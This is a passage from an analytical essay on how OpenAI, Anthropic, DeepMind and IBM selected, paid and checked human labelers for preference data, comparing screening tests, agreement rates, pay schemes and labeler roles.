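A more recent IBM study, *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025), came closer to isolating the effect of contact. It followed two groups of paid annotators for about a year. Both groups used the same software to write conversations that test whether a chatbot can answer from a collection of documents. A good conversation had to be hard enough that the annotator needed to correct the chatbot's answers and search for more passages.

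Seven annotators worked at IBM and could reach the researchers by email, Slack or video call. Forty worked for an outside company, and the researchers could not speak to them. Questions and feedback went through a company representative, who met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass on their comments.

The internal and external annotators both started with a pilot, and both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. The researchers then explained what they wanted, with examples, and added hints and a checklist to the software. They met the internal annotators online and sent the external ones revised instructions.

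| Average per conversation | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, after feedback | Internal, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers the annotator corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The pilot showed that the groups were similar before the feedback, so the large difference afterward is more informative than a single comparison would be. In a later review, 110 of 127 internal conversations passed (87%), compared with 173 of 251 external ones (69%).

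Much of the gap in the table arises because the internal annotators wrote almost twice as many questions per conversation. The gap per question is much smaller. The internal annotators corrected 92% of answers and used 2.3 different passages per question, while the external group corrected 71% and used 1.7.

Rosenthal and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, and the groups differed in more than contact. IBM paid its internal annotators by the hour, while external ones earned money only for accepted conversations, so they had an incentive to stop as soon as a conversation was good enough. The researchers acknowledge that pay may have affected quality. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years of experience, whereas two-thirds of the external ones who answered a survey had less than three. In a group of only seven, one or two very diligent people can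 also move the average.

The external annotators also improved, correcting almost three times as many answers per conversation as in the pilot, even though their feedback had come through an intermediary. The new hints and checklist may partly explain the improvement. Like Dow and colleagues' 2012 study of product reviews, the IBM project is better evidence about demonstrations than about the comparisons that made up OpenAI's Reddit data.

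## 2022: InstructGPT's screened contractors

In OpenAI's summarization work, labelers had one kind of task, and the researchers could describe a good summary well enough to check whether labelers recognized one. InstructGPT, by contrast, had to respond to whatever customers typed. Its labelers ranked responses to requests that came mostly from the Playground, a web page where customers tried out OpenAI's models. Of these requests, 45.6% asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% asked an open question, 11.2% asked for ideas, and only 4.2% asked for a summary.

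### Judging a stranger's request

InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what a customer wanted from the request, without seeing where the answer would appear, whereas labelers comparing summaries could check them against the original post. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer the intent as best they could and to skip requests that were very unclear or needed expertise they lacked. Labelers marked about 8% of the requests used to train the reward model as ambiguous and about 7% as containing sensitive content.

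The InstructGPT team at first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful" but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, insulted a protected group, or contained sexual or violent content.

Labelers also had to write the first requests, along with the answers for the model to imitate, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the older models. About 11,300 of the 12,700 requests in the training set of demonstrations came from labelers, although the team turned some of their instructions into several training examples each.

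To compare outputs, labelers scored each one from 1 to 7, answered the yes-or-no questions and then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. One ranking supplied from six pairs (for four outputs) to 36 (for nine), but all of them depended on one person's reading of one request. The number of comparisons is therefore much larger than the number of separate human judgments. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all requests together, the reward model overfit after a single pass, so they kept each request's pairs together in training.

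### Four tests for applicants

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. It kept the group small so that researchers could stay in close contact with labelers, as they had in the summarization project. For the new work, it wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Applicants took a screening test with four parts:

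| What applicants did | How OpenAI scored it | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sensitive text in a set of requests and outputs | Agreement with the researchers' own labels | 75% |
| Ranked several outputs for each customer request by overall quality | Agreement with the researchers' rankings | 75% |
| Wrote answers to a few sensitive requests that needed a nuanced response | Average of the researchers' ratings from 1 to 7 | 6 |
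| Named the topics or cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | The researchers' judgment | None |

"Sensitive" covered anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. The researchers used soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively, from anonymized results. They do not report how many people applied or passed, or how many items the test contained.

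These gaps make the cut-offs hard to interpret. An applicant who flagged nothing in the flagging test would agree with the researchers 80% of the time and pass if a fifth of the items were sensitive, but would score 50% and fail if half were.

The 75% cut-off for rankings looks demanding. If the team scored rankings pair by pair, 75% agreement is 0.50 after correction for chance, and OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time on summaries. A short test would also sort applicants poorly. On 100 independent pairs, an applicant whose true agreement rate is 70% would reach 75% about one time in six.

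OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive speech about many groups, but Ouyang and colleagues say the law barred them from hiring by demographic criteria. Instead, in the last part of the test, they asked applicants, "For what topics or cultural groups are you comfortable identifying sensitive speech?" Applicants who wanted the job had a reason to give a long list, and the researchers describe no check on the answers.

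The other three parts used the researchers' judgment as the standard. A careful applicant from a group the researchers know little about might disagree with them, for good reasons, on 30% of the flagging items. That applicant would score 70% and miss the cut-off. The test could therefore reject people who had the knowledge its last question was meant to identify.

### Help first in training, harm first in evaluation

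Throughout the project, the researchers amended instructions that were confusing or inconsistent and changed the yes-or-no questions as they learned what they wanted to measure. As a result, labelers did not answer every question for every request.

The instructions differed most between training and evaluation. Labelers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but reverse that order in the final evaluations, because the researchers said truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. Putting these first in training would have required the researchers to decide what the model should refuse to do. The right choice varies between applications, and the model might also have learned to refuse innocent requests.

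Under the evaluation instructions, labelers could make an exception and rate the more helpful output higher if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or a loan application. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

OpenAI selected labelers partly for their ability to notice harm, but told them to put helpfulness ahead of avoiding harm when they produced the training data. Their sensitivity could still affect a ranking when two outputs were about equally helpful. But the trained models usually followed harmful instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to write toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more toxic output than GPT-3, the model OpenAI had trained it from.

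The researchers also told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning answers that admit uncertainty, and this may have made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that labelers favored hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, stricter screening would not have helped, because the labelers were following instructions.

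### Who did the work, and what they thought of it

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and only 19 replied. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Half were men and 44% were women. Four people (22%) were Filipino, another 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. In the summarization project, 45% of those who answered the same question were American.

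Ouyang and colleagues describe the labelers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. By the survey's figures, that is true only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so Bangladeshi and Indian respondents may have chosen "Southeast Asian."

The same 19 people also answered questions about the job:

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
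|---|---|
| The instructions made clear what I was supposed to do | 100% |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 95% |
| The task was repetitive | 32% |
| I was paid fairly | 89% |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 100% |

Nobody who answered the survey called the pay unfair, and labelers praised the researchers' helpfulness and communication. But about half the team did not answer, and unhappy workers may have been less willing to reply to the people who employed them.

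The unanimous answer about clarity also doesn't show that labelers understood the task the same way. Everyone who replied thought the instructions were clear, but labelers still chose different outputs in about 27% of comparisons.

### The unscreened labelers agreed more

OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors to find out whether InstructGPT's outputs appealed only to the people who had trained it. These held-out labelers took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% ± 1.3 of the time, compared with 72.6% ± 1.5 for the screened labelers. If both figures describe choices between two outputs, agreement corrected for chance is 0.55 for the held-out labelers and 0.45 for the screened ones.

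The gap is too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that screening made labelers worse. Ouyang and colleagues do not say whether both groups judged the same items. The held-out labelers worked only on evaluation, where they often compared an output from GPT-3 with a much better one from InstructGPT. If the screened group's figure includes training data, it covers more pairs of outputs from similar models, which are harder to tell apart. The held-out labelers also probably used only the evaluation instructions, while the screened group's instructions had changed over time.

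Screening itself could have lowered agreement. People who notice more kinds of harm have more to weigh against helpfulness, and the last part of the test favored a team with varied knowledge. Unscreened labelers may have relied on a simple feature they all noticed, such as response length. The published results don't show which of these explanations is right.

Three of the screening test's four parts measured how closely applicants' judgments matched the researchers'. The InstructGPT paper omits this figure, which would be the most useful one for evaluating the test, and reports only how often labelers agreed with each other. The team could have given the held-out labelers the same screening items and compared their scores with those of the people it hired.

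### Would anyone have preferred GPT-3?

Ouyang and colleagues report that held-out labelers also ranked the models much as the screened ones did, preferring InstructGPT at about the same rate, though the paper shows the held-out group's results only in a chart. Screened labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 ± 3% of the time, and 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

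This is good evidence that the improvement did not just reflect the training team's own taste. It is weaker evidence about screening, because almost anyone can see a difference in quality this large. The skills that OpenAI screened for matter mainly on sensitive requests, which were rare. Suppose that 7% of the items are sensitive, and that on these, screened labelers choose the safer output 90% of the time and unscreened labelers 60%. Even if the safer output always came from the same model, that model's overall win rate would differ between the groups by only 2.1 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error.

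OpenAI had the same difficulty in its own evaluation, where labelers flagged most kinds of harmful content too rarely for the team to find statistically significant differences between models. A test of screening would need a set of mostly sensitive requests, like the one the researchers wrote for applicants.

The held-out group wrote no demonstrations either, so the comparison doesn't show how well unscreened contractors would have written careful answers to sensitive requests, which one part of the screening test measured.

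### Predicting the choices of new labelers

A second experiment tested the reward model. The researchers divided the labelers who had supplied comparisons into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data. They trained a reward model on the comparisons from four groups, tested it on those from the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. They ran the whole experiment three times with different random starting points.

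The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% ± 0.4 of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% ± 0.9 of those made by other labelers. (An appendix swaps the two figures, but the main text is more likely to be right, since a model should do better on labelers whose data it was trained on.) Guessing would be right half the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for new labelers, at 19.6 points instead of 22.4.

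InstructGPT's reward model was only slightly less accurate at predicting the choices of labelers whose data it had not been trained on, so most of what it had learned was common to the whole group. On familiar labelers, it predicted a person's choice about as often as another screened labeler agreed with that person.

The labelers in all five groups had passed the same screening test, read the same instructions and asked questions in the same chat room. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on some screened labelers can predict the preferences of others, but it can't show whether the model would do so for people the test would have rejected. Also, if one labeler in ten had very different views, the model could predict that person's preferences poorly with little effect on the average accuracy.

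### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues listed several groups whose preferences shaped the model, and were careful not to claim that they had trained it on human values in general. Paid labelers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the outputs. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room, so the model also learned their preferences and, indirectly, those of OpenAI.

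Customers also influenced the model, because their requests determined what it was trained on. A customer may want something that isn't good for the people who use its products, such as a chatbot that keeps them on its site for as long as possible. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees, which tilted the group toward those employees' contacts.

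The team says it showed only that the method can fit a model to a particular group for a particular purpose. It does not claim to have chosen the right group, and it considers satisfying everybody at once impossible. It suggests training models that can adopt the preferences of different communities, although such models would still affect people outside those communities. It adds that when a text mostly affects a minority, the judgments of labelers from that minority might deserve more weight.

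The data could not support that kind of weighting. To save money, OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so it often could not tell which requests labelers would disagree on.

According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the InstructGPT models became the default language models on the company's API, which other companies used to build products. The preferences of about 40 contractors and a few researchers therefore affected the products of many businesses.

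In *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey of the field, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues argue that a helpful and harmless chatbot needs labelers of varied backgrounds, because a narrow group can build its biases into the model. They also describe two standard ways to screen labelers, by their agreement with each other and by their agreement with experts. Both tend to remove people who see things differently, so a lab that recruits for variety and then screens this way will tend to lose the varied views it wanted, unless it decides which disagreements count as mistakes.

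### Extension, evidence or authority

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that this decision depends on what labelers are for, which developers seldom state. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about something the designers don't know. Or they may have authority, which means the designers should follow the labelers' decision even when they disagree.

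Evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a stated drug dose is safe, or the views of a community, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. These call for different people, so Coyne's three roles lead to four ways of choosing and checking labelers:

| What labelers provide | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extension of the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels |
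| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether labelers agree with each other |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Don't penalize disagreement with designers or other labelers |
| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | Should the system be able to write this? | Don't penalize disagreement with designers or other labelers |

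The labelers' role also affects how developers should combine their votes. Suppose seven of ten labelers call an output offensive. If the aim is to reproduce the designers' opinion, the other three are probably mistaken, and developers can use the majority vote. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, they should record the 70% figure, because the label "offensive" alone would leave out how many people disagreed.

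On this account, what the gap in agreement between the held-out and screened labelers means depends on the labelers' role. If they extend the researchers' judgment, their agreement with each other is at best an indirect measure of how well they do so, because they could all share a standard that the researchers reject. If they give evidence about facts, 77% agreement is a better sign than 73%, provided that their errors are independent. If they are a sample of public opinion, the lower figure is not a fault and may reflect a more varied group.

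Coyne reads InstructGPT mainly as a case of extension, because the researchers wrote that they were training the model on their own preferences, and they screened applicants for agreement with themselves. The question about cultural groups doesn't fit this reading well, because the researchers were using it to find knowledge they lacked. Coyne also counts the flagging test as a search for independent evidence, which is less convincing because applicants passed by matching the researchers' labels. By contrast, Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 project, where the researchers chose not to filter labelers by agreement, as relying on evidence.

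A lab that wants labelers to speak for the public but dismisses those who disagree with its researchers gets neither a fair sample of the public nor a fully consistent copy of its own views. It may also mislead people about who is responsible if it says that its labelers decided what counts as harmful. The lab made that decision itself if it chose and corrected the labelers until they agreed with it.

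Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne thinks labelers have authority over a model only if they represent the public as a group and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Being paid to label the model's outputs is not enough. One objection is that labelers can't be independent of the developer because they work for it. Coyne replies that governments create the agencies that supervise them. But such agencies usually have legal protection, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to pass a test of agreement with their employer to get the job.

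Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. A company may reasonably decide for itself whether its model sounds formal or excited, and hire people who can apply that taste. It should look for expertise on medical facts and consult the community about offensiveness. To decide whether a model should take sides in a political controversy, it should seek a representative group whose answer it will accept. InstructGPT's labelers handled all of these questions in a single ranking of overall quality, after one screening test.

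Separate groups would cost more to recruit and manage, and their judgments would sometimes conflict. Experts might judge an answer accurate while the community finds it offensive, and the developer would have to decide how much each judgment counts. Coyne doesn't say how to decide, but points out that any system that reduces several qualities to one reward already weights them, even if nobody chose the weights.

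## 2021–2022: crowdworkers at Anthropic and raters at DeepMind

OpenAI used agreement with its researchers to decide which labelers to keep, first for summaries and then in InstructGPT's screening test. Anthropic chose labelers by the quality of the conversations they wrote, not by agreement, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. DeepMind set a higher bar for agreement than InstructGPT's and asked its raters narrower questions.

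### What Anthropic told its labelers

Anthropic wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) chose these words because they were easy to remember and covered most of what the researchers wanted. They admitted that all three were at least somewhat subjective and that ideas of harm differ between people and cultures. They thought that those who deploy a model must take responsibility for their own definitions of these qualities.

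In its first large labeling project, Anthropic let labelers decide much of what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method rather than prescribe definitions. They hoped that varied data from many people would be as cost-effective as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

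Labelers talked with a model and, at each turn, chose one of two responses to continue with. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest response. On the harmlessness task, they tried to make the model misbehave (red teaming) and picked the more harmful response. The project collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

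The helpfulness task limited labelers' freedom by linking to a page of detailed instructions with examples, which told them to check specific claims, distrust web links and never reward a false statement. Labelers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues had not expected much fact-checking, but they noted that a dead link is probably one of the easiest falsehoods to expose. Labelers probably chose these responses because they hadn't clicked the links, not because they had an unusual idea of honesty.

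In the harmlessness task, labelers always continued with the more harmful response, so conversations got worse from turn to turn. The data therefore contained many examples of bad behavior but few of recovering from it. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised other teams to have labelers continue mainly with the better response.

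### Hiring people who wrote good conversations

Anthropic began with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the platform's "Masters" qualification. It had also tried the general and international workforce, where quality seemed considerably lower, although the researchers judged this from spot checks, not a systematic study.

About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers evaluated only these workers, reading their conversations for sophistication and variety. They invited the best to a Slack channel and kept working with them. They also vetted contractors from Upwork in a similar way. The resulting "select" group of about 30, half of them from Upwork, received the most important tasks. A second group of Masters workers did mostly red teaming, on a less regular schedule.

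Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who write well and have interesting conversations are also better judges of a model's responses. Writing was also much easier to check than judgment. In the only relevant result they report, labelers reviewed each other's conversations, and each person's performance as a reviewer agreed poorly with the researchers' spot checks of that person's conversations. This doesn't support the conjecture, but it doesn't refute it either, because the reviewing scores were noisy.

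A workforce this concentrated also makes the hoped-for range of judgments less likely. If 20 people supply 80% of the data, each supplies 4% on average, so a habit shared by five of them affects about a fifth of all comparisons. InstructGPT's screened team was about twice as large as the group that did most of Anthropic's work.

### Paying by the task and by the hour

Bai and colleagues found that the two platforms had opposite strengths:

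| | Mechanical Turk | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic paid | By the task | By the hour |
| Select group's weekly comparisons | 80% to 85% | 15% to 20% |
| Main advantage | Much more data, quickly | Easier to encourage very good conversations |
| Main problem | Rewards short conversations, and delays cost the worker money | Much less data from a group of similar size |

When Anthropic introduced a slower model, which wrote 16 responses and showed only the best, Mechanical Turk workers earned less per hour. After they reported this, Anthropic raised the pay. It also often paid bonuses to workers who had technical problems. This worked because the workers could contact the researchers, which most people on an open marketplace can't easily do.

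For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, and so earn at least $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15. Anthropic paid Upwork workers $20 an hour.

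About 50 people, again a minority of the workers, wrote about 80% of the nearly 39,000 attacks. Some used a template that asked the model for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. With 20 groups and 26 letters, a worker would have opening lines for 520 conversations, which would pay between $780 and $988. Anthropic would learn little from them after the first few. Ganguli and colleagues blame the templates on the incentive to finish as many tasks as possible, which had also led Scale's freelancers to pick the longest text in 2019.

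### Why gold tasks and peer review didn't work

Anthropic considered the usual checks, such as gold tasks, but they were a poor fit for its open conversations. Gold tasks require several labelers to judge the same items. In an open conversation, each labeler writes the questions, so no two labelers naturally see the same pair of responses.

The researchers then had labelers review each other's choices and measured how often reviewers agreed with the person who had held the conversation. This measure penalized labelers who asked harder questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer agrees with a careful labeler on 80% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. A labeler whose questions are 80% easy would score 77%, while an equally careful one whose questions are 80% hard would score 68%. Dismissing people with low scores would remove those who had the most demanding conversations,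 which were the kind Anthropic wanted.

Comparing people only on topics of similar difficulty might have solved part of this. But Anthropic updated its models often, about once a week in the last phase, and choosing between responses got harder as they improved, so a labeler's score could fall even if the labeler worked just as well as before. Bai and colleagues expected to find better methods later, and noted that they had gotten their results without sophisticated quality controls.

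Bai and colleagues thought labeler quality probably also improved during the project, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gain came from the weekly updates. They also suspected that labelers might have changed their expectations after getting used to better models, which is a form of labeler drift.

### Agreement of 63%

The researchers measured their agreement with the labelers only afterward, on about 320 comparisons. The two groups made the same choice about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correction for chance. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, where labelers had reached 77%, or 0.54 after the same correction.

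With 320 comparisons, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The sample may have been unusually hard, because the reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. If people did worse on it by a similar amount, the real figure would be in the high 60s. Conversations that can cover any subject are also harder to judge by a common standard than summaries of Reddit posts.

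The reward model had learned only from labelers, but its largest version agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did. This can happen when labelers share a standard but depart from it in different ways, because a model trained on many people's choices partly averages out their differences. Suppose the shared standard matches the researchers' choice on 80% of items, and each labeler follows it 72% of the time. Labelers and researchers would then agree on 63% of items, while a reward model that followed the standard 75% of the time would agree with researchers on 65%.

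Training also removes individual differences between labelers, whether they come from honest disagreement or carelessness, so the comparison doesn't show which kind Anthropic had. Training doesn't remove whatever labelers have in common. On a separate set of comparisons designed to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the intended response 86% of the time. In its three most confident mistakes, it scored a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. One of the misleading answers was presented as the result of a Google search and gave the number of US presidential electors as 270 instead of 538.

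Anthropic's researchers had written that answer themselves, and the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so the unfamiliar writing may have caused the mistake. But the mistake could also have come from labelers rewarding a confident tone without checking the facts. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge such text more by its form than its content.

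### How carefully Mechanical Turk workers read

A separate study, *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), shows how poor judgments of text on Mechanical Turk could be when researchers relied on the platform's own filters. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer first surveyed 45 papers that used the platform to evaluate generated stories, puns and similar text. Of these, 32 did not report how workers were qualified, and 35 did not report what workers were paid.

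They then ran the most common kind of evaluation themselves. Workers read a story of up to 150 words and rated its grammar, coherence, relevance to a prompt and likability from 1 to 5. Each experiment covered 200 stories with three workers per story, and nobody could take part in more than one experiment. The strictest of the main filters required an approval rate above 90%, at least 1,000 approved tasks and a location in an English-speaking country. Karpinska and colleagues repeated the experiment with this filter on three days, using the same human-written stories. The table gives agreement corrected for chance by a coefficient called Krippendorff's alpha:

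| | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| All filters, first day | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All filters, second day | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| All filters, third day | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

On the second day, workers who had passed every filter agreed about as often as if they had rated at random. Agreement may have been low partly because the stories were similar in quality, since ordinary rating errors easily hide small differences. But the time records suggest carelessness. Mechanical Turk recorded one worker as spending an average of 360 seconds on each story, while that worker's submissions were an average of 22 seconds apart. The worker had apparently accepted many tasks at once, so the platform's clock kept running on all of them.

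On average, 42% of ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story. At 20 cents a story, a worker who takes 22 seconds earns about $33 an hour, while one who takes 80 seconds earns $9. Raising the requirements to a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks hardly helped, since 35% of ratings still came from workers that fast. Buyers seldom reject work, and Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of workers have an approval rate of at least 98%.

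These results support some of Anthropic's choices. A worker's approval rate is weak evidence of care, whereas a sample of their conversations shows at least whether they put in effort. Having to write the next message also gives workers a reason to read the last response, much as the added questions in Kittur and colleagues' 2008 experiment made workers look at the article. Karpinska and colleagues found that workers scored human-written stories higher than GPT-2's only when they saw both side by side, while English teachers could tell them apart without this help. This is a good argument for collecting comparisons instead of ratings when labelers aren't experts.

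Anthropic's workers had longer and more varied tasks, better pay and more contact than the workers in the study, which also didn't test the Masters qualification. Its figures therefore can't be used to estimate how many of Anthropic's labelers were careless.

### People who were paid to provoke harm

Red teaming exposed labelers to text that could upset them, as OpenAI's bug had in 2019. Before it began, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed the safety of workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies.

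Anthropic left the task open so that labelers could avoid subjects that disturbed them. It asked for conversations that would make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" but did not require a particular topic or define harm. Labelers wrote a short description of their plan, talked to the model for about four turns, and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The instructions warned them about what they might see, encouraged breaks, and suggested alternating with more pleasant tasks.

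Reading other people's attacks was riskier, because reviewers couldn't choose the subject. Anthropic used only Upwork contractors for this, because it had a closer relationship with them. They could preview a conversation and skip it, and they talked to each other and to the researchers on Slack. Three of them rated the success of each of 1,000 attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement among their ratings and the original labeler's own was 0.32 after correction for chance, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

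The interviewees had also recommended paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of the content. Anthropic did this for the reviewers, at $20 an hour or more. But Mechanical Turk workers made up 95% of the red team, which provoked the harmful text, and Anthropic paid them by the set.

Anthropic asked reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average ratings were 0.31 for "upset," 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive." The 49 responses came from 15 people, who answered voluntarily and irregularly. People distressed by the work may have stopped answering or left, and one person could have been very upset even with an average this low.

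In late 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* described a way to use fewer human labels, collecting them only for helpfulness and relying on feedback from an AI model for harmlessness. The researchers still trained some models on human judgments of harm for comparison.

### DeepMind's super raters

DeepMind's GopherCite answers a question with a short claim and a word-for-word quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) reports that the team hired contractors on a public platform to provide comparisons and tested how well they agreed with the researchers. Contractors who made the same choice as the researchers on at least 85% of a test set became "super raters." All the training data came from this pool, which the team enlarged during the project.

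DeepMind's 85% bar is ten points above InstructGPT's cut-off for rankings and well above the 73% agreement that OpenAI's researchers had reached among themselves on summaries. DeepMind may have hired only people whose judgments closely matched its researchers', or its comparisons may have been easier. The design of the task makes the second explanation plausible.

Raters first decided whether each of the two answers was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable reply on the right topic, and supported if it came with enough evidence to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. An answer counted as unsupported if the rater needed any other information or knew that the answer was false. Raters then said which answer they preferred, with ties allowed.

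The quotation also made claims easier to check. GopherCite's raters had the evidence in front of them and could compare a sentence or two with the claim. Anthropic had told its labelers to check claims too, but they had to open a link or search the web to do it, and many didn't.

These yes-or-no ratings had a second use because, unlike comparisons, they apply to each answer separately. At the start of the project, DeepMind had the base model generate tens of thousands of answers, kept about 5,000 that raters judged good, and trained the model to imitate them. Labelers for InstructGPT had to write such examples themselves, which takes much longer than approving them.

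### One rule at a time

DeepMind's Sparrow was a dialogue model that could search Google and show the results as evidence for what it wrote. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese and colleagues split good behavior into separate written rules, and raters judged a conversation against one rule at a time.

Both projects addressed the 2019 complaint by Ziegler and colleagues that labelers had to decide which of several faults was worst. Suppose one answer is on topic but has no evidence, while another has good evidence but misses the point of the question. Two raters may agree on these strengths and faults but still prefer different answers. A single overall choice would record only their disagreement, while separate questions let researchers see that the raters judged each quality the same way but weighed them differently.

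The researchers still have to decide how much each criterion counts. GopherCite's raters answered narrower questions before making an overall choice, and DeepMind selected raters who made that choice as its researchers would. A lab that uses rules must decide how much breaking each rule should count against an answer, and whether being very helpful can make up for it.

Narrow questions require more labeling. For each pair of responses, a GopherCite rater gave five answers, two about each response and one overall preference. Checking 1,000 replies against each of 20 rules would take 20,000 judgments, and most would concern a rule that the reply had no chance of breaking.

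Most replies follow any given rule, so even careless raters can agree very often by chance. A lab therefore needs replies that are likely to break the rule. It can get them by asking people to provoke the model into breaking it, as Anthropic did for harmful replies in general.

A list of rules will miss harms its writers didn't foresee. When Anthropic's reviewers sorted attacks by type, they could choose from 20 labels, drawn partly from published lists of harms, but they still often used "Other". A labeler who picks the worse of two responses can penalize a type of harm even if no list includes it.

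Raters can correctly judge that a quotation supports a claim even when the claim is false. If someone asks what happens when you break a mirror, a model could reply that you will have seven years of bad luck and quote a website that says so. A rater who knows this is false should reject the answer, but on an unfamiliar subject they might not notice the error. Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of questions that needed an explanation. Menick and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure truth. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, GopherCite sometimes found misleading evidence, even in authoritative sources.

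### Careless answers or honest differences

DeepMind's test would have removed many of the people who labeled for Anthropic. Whether that would have improved the data depends on why they disagreed with Anthropic's researchers. Aroyo and Welty had argued in 2015 that disagreement is often informative, but the 63% agreement rate between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers could have several causes, which call for different responses.

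Some of the disagreement was probably error, since hardly anyone would knowingly prefer a dead link to a working one. Some could also come from different readings of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third useful for taking action. These people may share the same values and disagree only because the word was vague. In that case, clearer questions would help, and Anthropic's decision not to define the word would have caused disagreement without capturing any real variety of opinion. People may also understand the question the same way and still disagree about, for example, whether a joke is harmful.

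A lab can separate error from the other two causes by showing labelers some comparisons again weeks later. Two people who share a standard and make mistakes equally often should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with their own earlier answers. If Anthropic's labelers and researchers had repeated their own choices only 65% of the time, error alone would nearly explain their 63% agreement. At 90%, most of the disagreement would have come from different standards. Repeating 5% of the project's comparisons would have required about 8,000 extra labels.

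Ghafouri and colleagues used consistency to filter annotators in two more recent datasets. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes, but random errors should mostly cancel out in an average, so the 13-point shift suggests a shared bias. A lab that keeps every annotator for the sake of diversity may therefore train its model partly on answers that the same people would not give again.

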